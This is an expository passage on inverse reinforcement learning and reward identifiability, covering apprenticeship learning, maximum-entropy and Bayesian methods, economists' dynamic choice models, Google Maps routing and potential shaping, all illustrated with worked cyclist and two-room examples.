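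Most observers also don't see an expert's complete policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a machine can do well without it, and even without finding the right reward weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature counts, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. Two policies with equal feature counts therefore have equal value, whatever the weights. This means that a machine that matches the expert's feature counts does as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, even if the machine doesn't know that function.

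Their algorithm starts a list of policies with an arbitrary one. It finds the weights for which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It repeats this until the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance. The machine then picks a policy from the list at random, using probabilities that bring its average counts as close as possible to the expert's.

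The number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features, not on the number of situations. Abbeel and Ng's formula implies that, with two features and a discount factor of 0.9, about 1,750 demonstrations are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the learned policy's value is within 1 of the expert's, on a scale from −10 to 10.

Matching the cyclist's counts is easy, but it does not explain her choices. When the flat route takes 40 minutes, she averages 38 minutes and 0.2 hills a trip, and a machine can match this by taking the flat route with probability 0.8. But a perfect optimiser would use both routes only if they were equally good, which means that one hill would have to be exactly as bad as 10 extra minutes. During the roadworks, the same reasoning gives exactly 20 minutes, so only zero weights on time and hills fit both cases. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm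 may not recover the expert's reward function; they wanted a machine that performs as well as the expert.

### A belief about the weights

In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced a Bayesian method that allowed for imperfect choices. Rawat and Rust identify it as the first in inverse reinforcement learning to use the softmax formula as a likelihood. The method starts with a prior belief about the reward function and updates that belief with Bayes' rule, as the letting agent did.

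Suppose an observer considers three pairs of weights for the cyclist equally likely, then watches ten trips during the roadworks, five on each route:

| Minute | Hill | Cost of a hill | Chance of flat route at 40 minutes | Chance at 50 minutes | Belief after ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −1.89 | 38 minutes | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| −0.139 | −2.77 | 20 minutes | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
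| −0.30 | −4.39 | 15 minutes | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Trips in normal traffic could never have changed this belief, because all three pairs predict them equally well. A Bayesian observer can see that the evidence has not determined which pair is correct, but a method that returned a single answer would hide this.

With more weights there are too many combinations to list. Ramachandran and Amir's program instead samples reward functions using a random walk that visits more probable ones more often. Each step may involve solving the person's decision problem again. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had demonstrated the approach only in fairly simple environments.

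Ramachandran and Amir also used the Bayesian view to show that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method implicitly assumes a prior in which most rewards are expected to be zero. The method's answer is the most probable reward function under that prior.

Their model can give equally good routes different probabilities when one action leads to more options than another. Suppose that a left turn leads straight to the office, while a right turn leads to a fork whose two branches also lead to the office, and that all three routes are equally good. The model assumes that the rider expects to choose perfectly after this turn, so left and right have the same value and each gets a probability of 1/2. The two right-hand routes split their 1/2 equally, so each is half as likely as the left-hand route.

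### Maximum causal entropy

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues asked which policy an observer should infer when several match the observed feature counts. Suppose the cyclist has a third route, which takes 20 minutes and crosses two hills. A rider who takes the three routes 80, 20 and 0 per cent of the time averages 38 minutes and 0.2 hills, and so does a rider who takes them 90, 0 and 10 per cent of the time.

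The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the policy that spreads its probabilities most evenly while matching the counts, because any other choice would add a pattern that the counts do not support. Here the probabilities are about 82.6, 14.7 and 2.6 per cent.

Ziebart's first version maximised the entropy of whole journeys, which includes randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices. Gleave and Toyer explain that this biases the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes. For example, the model would overestimate a rider's chance of heading for an unreliable ferry simply because the ferry is unreliable. Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 version uses causal entropy, which adds up only the randomness of each choice, given what the person knew when making it. The two versions give the same results if every action has only one possible outcome.

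To maximise entropy subject to matching the counts, a mathematician attaches a multiplier to each feature. These multipliers turn out to be the reward weights, and the resulting policy is softmax choice. The value of a situation, however, is no longer the value of its best action. With σ = 1, it is

V(s) = log(sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all available actions a).

This "soft" value is higher when there are several good actions. At the fork, the second branch adds log 2 to the value of turning right, so the rider turns right with probability 2/3 and takes each of the three routes with probability 1/3.

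That is not always an improvement. If the two branches only pass on either side of a small park, the second gives the rider little extra reason to turn right. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews several corrections that transport researchers have developed for overlapping routes.

A program finds the weights by repeating a loop. In the backward pass, it starts at the destination and works back, computing soft values and choice probabilities under the current weights. In the forward pass, it follows those probabilities from the start of the journey and adds up the features that a rider would accumulate on average. It then updates each weight:

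change in weight = step size × (observed feature count − expected feature count).

If the real person accumulated more of a feature than the model expected, its weight goes up. The loop ends when the counts match.

Suppose the record contains equal numbers of the cyclist's trips with and without roadworks. She averages 39 minutes and 0.35 hills per trip. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 37.5 minutes and 0.5 hills. The first update correctly lowers the weight of a hill but makes the weight of a minute positive, because she spends longer riding than someone who chose at random. As the weight of a hill falls further, the model starts to predict too many minutes, particularly during the roadworks, and the weight of a minute falls below zero. The weights settle at −0.139 for a minute and −2.77 for a hill.

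Weights that match the feature counts also make the recorded choices as probable as possible, at least when each action has only one possible outcome. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two criteria can favour different weights when the record is finite and chance affects what happens next. If the ferry happened to run unusually often while the observer was watching, the feature counts would reflect that luck, whereas the likelihood depends only on what the rider chose each time.

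Count matching is easier to compute in such cases because, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a program can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the method's excess error in predicting behaviour, whereas earlier guarantees required four times as many demonstrations for the same reduction.

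### The economists' version

The economists' hidden-tastes model gives the same choice probabilities. Kang proves this by solving each model for a single choice and then working through time.

In the entropy model, a person with action values Q(a) picks probabilities p(a) to maximise the average of Q(a) − log p(a). At the maximum, Q(a) − log p(a) must be the same for every action, or the person could raise this average by shifting probability between actions. So p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)), which is the softmax formula, and the maximum average is the log of the sum of exp(Q(a)) over all actions.

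In the hidden-tastes model, each action's total is Q(a) plus a random draw from a Gumbel distribution. The chance that every total is below some number x is the product

exp(−exp(−(x − Q(1)))) × exp(−exp(−(x − Q(2)))) × … = exp(−exp(−x) × sum of exp(Q(a))).

The highest total therefore also has a Gumbel distribution. If the hidden rewards average zero, its mean is again log(sum of exp(Q(a))). A similar calculation gives the softmax formula for the probability that a particular action has the highest total.

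Both models thus give a situation the same value as well as the same choice probabilities. They also use the value of tomorrow's situation in the same way to calculate today's Q, so they also give sequences of choices the same probabilities.

For the cyclist in normal traffic, the flat route has a reward of −5.55 and the hilly one −6.93. The soft value of having both is −5.32, while her average reward from minutes and hills is −5.82. The difference of 0.50 is the entropy of her policy in the entropy model, and the average hidden reward of the route she takes in the economists' model, since she goes over the hill on days when something makes it worth the effort.

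Rust's nested fixed-point method estimates the weights using two loops. The outer loop proposes weights. For each proposal, the inner loop must compute the value of every situation before the program can check how well the weights explain the recorded choices. The work in each step of the inner loop can grow with the cube of the number of situations, so ten times as many situations can mean a thousand times as much work. Ziebart's loop also has to repeat work, because each update needs a new backward pass.

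Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller's two-step method of 1993 avoids most of this. The first step estimates the choice probabilities and the dynamics directly from the record, which together determine how much of each feature the person accumulates after each action, given their actual behaviour. The second step fits the weights as if each choice were a one-off decision.

In the bedtime example, watching a film tonight adds one film now and one tired day tomorrow, which counts as 0.9 after discounting. Nothing later changes, because this person is equally likely to go to bed early whether rested or tired. The observer can therefore write

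Q(film) − Q(early night) = 1 × weight of a film + 0.9 × weight of a tired day

without working out the best policy for any set of weights. With the true weights of 1 and −2, the difference is −0.8, as before.

However, errors in the first step carry over into the second. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed correcting this by computing new choice probabilities from the fitted weights and repeating the second step. Rawat and Rust report that if this process converges, it gives the same estimate as maximising the likelihood of the choices with the nested method, usually in less time.

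### Learning without known dynamics

It is hard to write down the dynamics of a walking robot, or the probability that a serial novel will continue in a particular way. So Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel's guided cost learning (2016) keeps Ziebart's update but estimates the expected counts from sample runs. It reweights the runs to correct for the imperfect policy that produced them, and improves that policy only a little between updates. A neural network calculates the reward, so a designer doesn't have to choose the features.

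Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, also from 2016, trains two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given action in a given situation came from the human demonstrator. The other controls the machine, which learns by trial and error and receives more reward for actions that the discriminator rates as more likely to be the human's. As the imitation improves, the discriminator must detect subtler differences. With enough training, the machine should match how often the demonstrator takes each action in each situation, which is a stricter requirement than matching a few average counts.

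With this method, the designer doesn't have to specify the dynamics or solve the whole decision problem at every update. The machine still has to practise, in a simulator or in the real world. The method also doesn't produce a useful reward function. If the imitation is perfect, the discriminator assigns a probability of one half to everything, so no behaviour scores higher than any other. Before that point, its scores reflect the dynamics as well as the demonstrator's preferences, and later adversarial methods try to separate the two.

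Other methods need neither known dynamics nor practice because they use the recorded transitions. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) combined the two-step approach with temporal-difference learning, which estimates future totals from the situations that followed each action. With many records, these situations can be used in place of the probabilities. Rawat and Rust caution that such methods still assume people's expectations match what usually happens, and that sparse data can make the estimated rewards unreliable.

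Flexible methods also tend to lack a trustworthy margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) derives confidence intervals for quantities such as the value a person would get from following a different policy. The intervals don't require the reward to be a weighted sum of chosen features, but they do require choices to follow a softmax rule.

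### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues tested several of these methods on Google's road network, which has about 200 million segments. The features included predicted travel time, distance, speed limit and road surface. Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

Maximum entropy was slow on this scale, and sometimes unstable. Journeys have no discount factor, and the soft value sums over every possible journey, including those that circle a block many times. If the penalty for each lap is too small, the sum is infinite. Barnes and colleagues' method applies softmax choice to the next few steps and assumes the single best path after that. With a horizon of ten steps, it trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate. They suggest that travellers may also consider many possibilities nearby and approximate the rest.

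They ran their main comparison in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of drives for which the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took:

| Method | Weighted sum of features | Neural network plus a parameter for every segment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian, most probable reward only | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Ten-step horizon | 45.5 | 50.3 |

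The baseline, which combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, scored 42.7. Methods that allowed for imperfect choices scored about three percentage points higher than maximum margin, and the larger reward model added another four or five. The three softmax methods scored about the same.

The 16 to 24 per cent improvement is the relative increase in exact matches over this baseline. For driving worldwide, matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent of trips. The 24 per cent figure is for two-wheelers such as mopeds, for which the researchers did not have worldwide data.

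An inferred reward can compensate for errors in the data instead of reflecting preferences. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives an example from Nottingham, where the map marked a road as private because it had a gate. The gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly used the road, so the model gave that segment a large positive reward. This reward offsets the map's mistake and presumably doesn't reflect any special preference for the road. If Google corrected the map but kept the reward, the model would overvalue the road.

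Exact matches also measure agreement with what drivers did, which may not be what was best for them. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so some drivers may have been following the app's suggestions. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward function can reproduce current routes but still poorly predict how travellers would respond to a toll or a road closure.

### Demonstrations for language models

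A language model also acts in sequence. Its situation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers can train it on human-written answers by raising the probability it gives to each token in those answers. This is behavioural cloning, unlike RLHF, which starts from raters' comparisons.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention aligning language models as a task for which people may find it easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to specify a reward. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so their results imply that matching feature counts and maximising the likelihood give the same answer for this task, even with a limited number of demonstrations.

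They also prove that cloning is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning if the reward for an action can be the log of any probability the clone might assign to it. Under that condition, a developer who trains a model to copy human answers has already fitted a reward function, in which a token with a probability of 0.5 has a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69. To get a different result from the same answers, the developer has to restrict the reward function, for example to a weighted sum of accuracy, length and politeness. The restriction could help the model handle unfamiliar requests, but only if those features capture what people wanted from the answers.

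## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

Even unlimited data about behaviour leave several reward functions possible, a condition known as partial identifiability. For example, a reward equal to the log of each token's probability reproduces a language model's behaviour exactly, but it hardly describes the wishes of the people who wrote its training answers.

The problem remains under ideal conditions. Suppose that a person follows softmax choice exactly, and that an observer knows σ, the discount factor, the dynamics and the person's whole policy. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out, a long enough record can supply the policy and the dynamics. A softmax chooser tries every action sooner or later, so if every situation keeps coming up, the observer only has to count how often each action occurs and where it leads.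 (Doubts about whether people really choose this way add further uncertainty.)

### Zero, scale and constants

A person who chose perfectly would reveal even less. Their behaviour would always fit a reward of zero for everything, as well as a reward of 1 for whatever they do in each situation and 0 for anything else. Softmax choice rules out the zero reward in most cases. If every situation offers two actions, for example, someone with nothing to gain would take each of them half the time.

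Assuming softmax choice still doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, as the cyclist's weights showed. If one person cares twice as much as another and is also twice as erratic, the two will behave identically. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting σ to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

The zero point is arbitrary too. With a discount factor of 0.5, adding 5 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10, which affects no choice. We therefore can't tell from behaviour whether someone is choosing between good options or bad ones. Tran and colleagues note that a constant does matter if people's choices affect the number of steps. If the cyclist's reward accumulates minute by minute, adding 0.2 per minute changes the weight on each minute from −0.139 to 0.061, and she would then prefer the longer of two flat routes.

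### Counting the missing numbers

A reward function for S situations with A actions in each consists of S × A numbers. A policy has only S × (A − 1) free numbers, because the action probabilities in each situation must sum to 1. Cao and colleagues observe that this leaves S numbers undetermined, one for each situation. With 100 situations and 10 actions, the reward function has 1,000 numbers and a complete policy supplies 900.

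These numbers are missing because people only choose between actions available in the same situation. When σ is 1, the log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Q values, as it did for the early night and the film. But nobody chooses between an early night when rested and an early night when tired. The observer can therefore add any number to the Q values of all the actions in one situation, and a different number to those in another, without changing any predictions.

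Two observations were enough to find the two weights only because the observer had already assumed that only minutes and hills mattered to the cyclist.

### Potential shaping

The changes to a reward function that leave behaviour the same have a definite form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described it while working on a different problem. Designers often give a learning machine extra rewards as hints. If a robot gets a point for each step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping away, it may learn to walk back and forth collecting points. Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" in such hints to rewards that do not come from a potential, which is a number Φ(s) attached to each situation s. A hint based on a potential adds

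discount factor × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

to the reward. This is potential shaping. If the robot's potential is higher nearer the door, it gains by stepping forward and loses by stepping back, and walking back and forth earns it no more in hints than standing still.

Adding up the hints shows why they leave behaviour alone. Write γ for the discount factor, and suppose that a person passes through situations s0, s1, s2 and so on. The hints add

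γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + … = −Φ(s0).

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the last discounted potential shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer. The total therefore changes by the same amount whatever the person does after s0. If the outcomes are uncertain, the average total also changes by that amount.

Each Q(s, a) therefore falls by Φ(s), whichever action a is. In the softmax formula,

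exp((Q(s, a) − Φ(s))/σ) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) × exp(−Φ(s)/σ).

The last factor is the same for every action in the situation, so it cancels when the formula divides by the sum over actions. Kang gives the corresponding proof for the entropy and hidden-tastes models. Lowering every Q in a situation by Φ also lowers that situation's soft value by Φ, so the shift carries back consistently from tomorrow's values to today's.

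If rewards depend only on the situation and the action, potential shaping is also the only change to the reward function that leaves softmax choices the same. When two reward functions produce the same policy, their Q values can differ only by an amount that is the same for every action in a given situation. These amounts, with the sign reversed, are the potential that turns one reward function into the other. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for the hidden-tastes model in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it for the entropy model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended it to continuous situations and actions, such as a car's position and the angle of its steering wheel.

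### Two rooms

Suppose a person spends each hour in one of two rooms, A and B, and only B is heated. An hour in A has a reward of 0 and an hour in B has a reward of 1. Each room has two buttons, "stay" and "switch", which determine where the person spends the next hour. The discount factor is 0.5.

If room A has a potential of 0 and room B has a potential of 4, the reward for pressing "stay" in B, for example, becomes 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −1.

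| Room | Button | Next room | True reward | Shaped reward | True Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | Switch | B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Stay | B | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| B | Switch | A | 1 | −3 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

With either reward function, the better button in each room is ahead by 0.5. If σ is 1, the person presses it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62 in both cases.

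Yet the true rewards describe a person who likes the heated room, while the shaped rewards describe one who enjoys moving to B, dislikes every hour spent there, and usually stays because leaving would be worse.

Suppose a helper can carry the person from one room to the other. With the true rewards, and choosing as well as possible from then on, the person can expect a value of 2 from starting in B and 1 from starting in A. With the shaped rewards, the values are −2 and 1, so a helper who relied on them would carry the person out of the heated room. No record of button presses could correct this mistake. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can assign any value at all to each situation, and exactly one reward function will then fit both those values and the policy:

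reward = σ × log(probability of the action) + value of this situation − discount factor × expected value of the next situation.

Here, as in the rest of their analysis, "value" means the soft value of the entropy model.

### The log of the policy as a reward

If the observer sets all these values to zero, only the first term is left. With σ = 1, the reward in both rooms is then log 0.62, or about −0.47, for pressing the more usual button and log 0.38, or about −0.97, for pressing the other.

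This reward function fits perfectly because it makes the future irrelevant. The soft value of each room is log(0.62 + 0.38) = log 1 = 0, so the person has no reason to care where they spend the next hour. Only the immediate rewards count, and the softmax formula turns these logs back into the original probabilities. The reward function leaves out the heating and describes someone who is indifferent between the rooms but likes pressing their usual buttons. Anyone can construct such a function for any policy that gives every action some probability, so a perfect fit is no evidence that an observer has discovered what a person wants.

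van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log of the policy, used as the reward, still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the starting point, the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Suppose the person starts in A. With the true rewards, always pressing "stay" is worth 0, while moving to B and staying there is worth 1. With the log rewards, the two policies are worth −1.95 and −0.95. Both values are wrong, but the difference is still 1, because potential shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount.

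### New dynamics

Now suppose an electrician crosses the wires in room B, so "stay" sends the person to A and "switch" keeps them in B. The buttons in A work as before.

With the true rewards, the best policy is to go to B and press "switch" every hour, which is worth 2 to someone who starts in B. A machine that takes its rewards from the shaped column will do something else. It will press "switch" in A for a reward of 2 and "stay" in B for −1, since "switch" in B costs 3. The person therefore alternates between the rooms. Measured by the true rewards, this is worth

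1 + 0.5² + 0.5⁴ + … = 4/3

to someone who starts in B, a third less than they could have had.

The machine goes wrong because the reward of −3 included a penalty for leaving B. The table still applies that penalty to the "switch" button, which no longer takes anyone out of the room. The log rewards lead to the same mistake because they are higher for the usual buttons, wherever those buttons now lead. A machine that maximises them does no better than one that copies the person's habits, even though inferring rewards was supposed to help in new circumstances.

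Changing the discount factor can lead to worse choices even with the original wiring. Suppose a machine acts for the person, using the shaped rewards but a higher discount factor of 0.9, which gives later rewards more weight. Staying in B now looks worse than leaving, so the machine moves the person to A and keeps them there. For someone who starts in B, this is worth 1 under the true rewards, while staying in B would be worth 10.

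One could try to avoid the wiring problem by making the reward depend on the next situation as well as the action. The penalty for leaving B would then apply only when the person actually left. Ng and colleagues prove that potential shaping in this form preserves the best policies under any dynamics.

But letting rewards depend on the next situation creates another ambiguity, because choices reveal only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a neighbour's baby disturbs half of someone's early nights, leaving them tired the next morning. An early night has an average reward of 2 if the person gets 2 however they wake up, or if they get 10 for waking rested and −6 for waking tired. If the baby moves away, the average stays at 2 in the first case but rises to 10 in the second.

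*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that this ambiguity has no limit. Whatever average reward we choose for each action whose consequences have changed, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and has exactly those averages under the new dynamics. In the rewired room, for instance, nobody had ever pressed "stay" in B and ended up in A, so the old record does not restrict the reward for doing so. If rewards cannot depend on the next situation, this second ambiguity disappears, but potential shaping remains and can cause the mistakes described above.

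### What each source of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues also worked out what an observer with unlimited data of different kinds still could not determine about the reward function. They allow rewards to depend on the next situation. A trajectory is a complete sequence of situations and actions from a starting point, and a fragment is any finite stretch of one. "Noisy" comparisons follow the softmax formula with a known σ. The table leaves out rewards for events that cannot happen in the observed environment, which none of these kinds of data can reveal.

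| Source | What unlimited data leave open | Enough to find a best policy under the same dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every equally good action | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Softmax policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes | Yes |
| Exact total reward of each trajectory | Potential shaping with zero potential at every starting point | Yes |
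| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting point | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which ones are zero | Not always |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over trajectories | The scale, and potential shaping with equal potential at every starting point | Yes |

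Many reward functions are consistent with the same optimal demonstrations. In the two rooms, a perfect optimiser's choices show only that "switch" is better in A and "stay" is better in B. An hour in B could be worth 1 or 100, and the inferior buttons could be worse by any amount. Rewards in places the person never visits can also be almost anything, as long as they are not so high that the person should have gone there.

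Even exact scores for whole trajectories do not determine the reward at each step. Suppose everyone starts in room A, moves to B and stays there. The true rewards add up to 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, and the shaped rewards add up to 2 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 1. The totals also agree for every other trajectory from A, because A has a potential of zero.

Comparisons of fragments are more informative because they can isolate a single step. In this idealised setting, a rater can compare one step with an empty fragment, whose reward is zero. If the rater prefers an hour in B to no hour 73 times in 100, and σ is 1, the reward for that hour is log(73/27), or about 1.

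Raters seldom get to choose comparisons so freely. If the two clips in every pair are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every moment changes both totals by the same amount, so a developer cannot infer the constant from the comparisons. When raters only compare answers to the same prompt, a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. So if an answer to one prompt scores 2.0 and an answer to another scores 0.5, that is no evidence that raters would prefer the first.

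A rater who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how close two options are. Error-free comparisons reveal only their order. Order was not enough for Ana's travel agent, and for the same reason it may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Choices between lotteries show how much better one option is than another, as they did for Ana. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing the same comparison many times.

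### When the ambiguity matters

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes between using inferred rewards to imitate someone and using them to understand what that person wants. For imitation, it doesn't matter which of the reward functions that fit the behaviour is true. For example, a navigation app can recommend routes without knowing which one is true, as long as the road network stays the same.

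Some predictions about changed circumstances are also safe. Suppose one of the buttons in room A breaks, but the others still lead where they did before. Van der Laan and colleagues show that all reward functions that fit the original softmax policy predict the same behaviour when the person has fewer actions to choose from. Potential shaping does not change how the remaining actions compare.

Predictions are less dependable when actions start to have different consequences. If cars became more reliable, two reward functions that fit today's owners equally well could give different predictions of when they would replace their cars. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules change when government policy does. To predict the new decisions, an economist has to know more about people's rewards than their old behaviour can reveal.

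Judgements about welfare can go wrong even if nothing changes. In the bedtime example, an observer who knows σ can work out that a late film leaves a rested person 0.8 worse off than an early night would, because both options start from the same situation. But the observer can't tell whether the person is better off waking up rested or tired, because potential shaping can raise the value of being tired by any amount without changing any bedtime. A helper who could make the person wake up fully rested therefore can't tell from the record whether doing so would help.

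## Assumptions and experiments that reduce the ambiguity

The button presses leave two numbers undetermined, one for each room. To find them, the observer must either assume something about the rewards or see the person in other circumstances.

### Fixing one reward in each situation

Economists usually reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the observer already knows the reward of one action in each situation, called the anchor action. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that choice probabilities determine the differences between Q values, and Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that the anchors then determine all the other rewards.

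Suppose the observer knows that pressing "stay" has a reward of 0 in room A and 1 in room B. Write V(A) and V(B) for the soft values of the rooms. As before, with σ = 1, a reward equals the log of the action's probability, plus the value of this room, minus the discounted value of the next. "Stay" leads back to the same room, so

room A: 0 = log 0.38 + V(A) − 0.5 × V(A), which gives V(A) = 1.95

room B: 1 = log 0.62 + V(B) − 0.5 × V(B), which gives V(B) = 2.95.

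The same formula now gives the rewards for "switch":

room A: log 0.62 + 1.95 − 0.5 × 2.95 = 0

room B: log 0.38 + 2.95 − 0.5 × 1.95 = 1.

These are the true rewards. If the observer had wrongly assumed that "stay" has a reward of 0 in both rooms, they would have calculated a V(B) of 0.95 and a reward for "switch" of 1 in A and −1 in B. This reward function leaves out the heating and describes someone who likes entering B and dislikes leaving it. It still predicts every button press perfectly, as would the reward function calculated from any other assumption about the anchor.

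Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) points out that any anchor will do if the aim is to find some reward function that fits. Any anchor can fit the observed behaviour, but a helper who relied on the wrong one would again carry the person out of the heated room.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) describes a similar problem in studies of firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers rarely have data on entry costs or scrap values (what a firm's assets sell for when it closes), so they usually set one of the costs or the scrap value to zero. If they set the fixed cost of operating to zero, profits look high, and the model needs high entry costs and scrap values to explain firms' behaviour. It then overestimates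 how many firms would enter and leave if the government paid a percentage of entry costs.

An anchor is more plausible when the action ends the decision problem. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues used one in a 2026 study of serial fiction, where readers can stop at any point and stopping has a payoff of zero. For example, suppose that 90 per cent of readers go on to an episode, and 80 per cent of those go on to the next. Reading the first episode has a Q value of log(90/10), or 2.20. The soft value of reaching the next decision is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If the discount factor is 0.9, the reward for the episode itself is 2.20 − 0.9 × 1.61 = 0.75.

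The payoff from stopping might not always be zero, though. If the first episode ends on a cliffhanger and stopping there has a payoff of −1, the true reward for that episode is 1.65. The observer has attributed part of that reward to the next episode.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it is enough to know the average reward in each situation under some fixed policy, instead of the reward for a single action. An observer might be able to measure that average in a separate set of data.

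### Watching people in different environments

Suppose the observer keeps watching after the electrician crosses the wires in room B. The true rewards predict that the person will press "switch" there 62 per cent of the time, since that button now keeps them in the warm room. The shaped rewards from the earlier table predict about 4 per cent, so a few hours of button presses would be enough to reject the shaped rewards.

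Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments determines the reward function up to a constant, provided the environments differ in the right way. Each environment gives a formula for the same rewards, in which the value of each situation is unknown. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each action in each situation. The two-room example therefore has four equations in four unknowns, which are the values of both rooms under both wirings.

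The condition in Cao and colleagues' theorem is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent one that a computer can check from the dynamics and discount factors alone. The number of independent equations must be one less than the number of unknowns, because behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. The two wirings meet this condition, with three independent equations for four unknowns.

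The same theorem covers people who face the same dynamics but have different discount factors. An observer can't easily make someone more patient, so in practice this means comparing different people and assuming that they want the same things. If that assumption is false, the records will often contradict each other, which never happens with a wrong anchor. For example, no reward function fits both a person who lives with the old wiring and a person who lives with the new wiring but cares half as much about heating.

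Some rewards can't be identified however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for situations that include something the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather or, for a small investor, the stock market. A person may much prefer sunny days, but their behaviour won't show it, because the preference adds the same amount to the value of every policy.

A machine may not need to learn such rewards. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward function that fits two environments produces the best policy in a third. The remaining ambiguity must not affect which policy is best in the third environment either. For example, a taste for sunshine doesn't affect the best policy wherever people can't change the weather.

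The observer can reduce the ambiguity by choosing the environments in which a person acts. Cao and colleagues report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 how suitably chosen environments reveal a reward function up to its scale and an added constant, even if the person never makes a mistake. Their result applies to rewards that depend only on the situation. An experimenter could, for instance, offer someone a choice between staying in one room for good and a gamble between a better room and a worse one, then vary the odds until the person has no preference. Those odds show where the first room's value lies between the other two.

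A machine can also do this while it works with someone. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) considers a person trying to reach a target in a maze while a machine unlocks doors without knowing where the target is. The machine creates a new maze each round by choosing which doors to open, and the person's route rules out some possible targets. In experiments on mazes and randomly generated problems, the machine estimated the rewards much better than it could from a fixed environment.

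### When two environments are too similar

These theorems assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows what can go wrong with a finite record of behaviour. In a version of its example, there are two buildings, each with a cold room A and a heated room B. In the first building, the person spends the next hour in A with probability 0.75 whichever button they press. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one button in A raises it to 0.26.

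With a discount factor of 0.9, someone who values an hour of heating at 1 presses that button 49.8 per cent of the time, and someone who dislikes the heating just as much presses it 50.2 per cent of the time. The two buildings pass Rolland and colleagues' test, but it would take tens of thousands of presses to tell these people apart. With fewer, the observer might easily conclude that someone who likes the heating prefers the cold. A machine that relied on this conclusion in a building with working buttons would keep that person in the wrong room.

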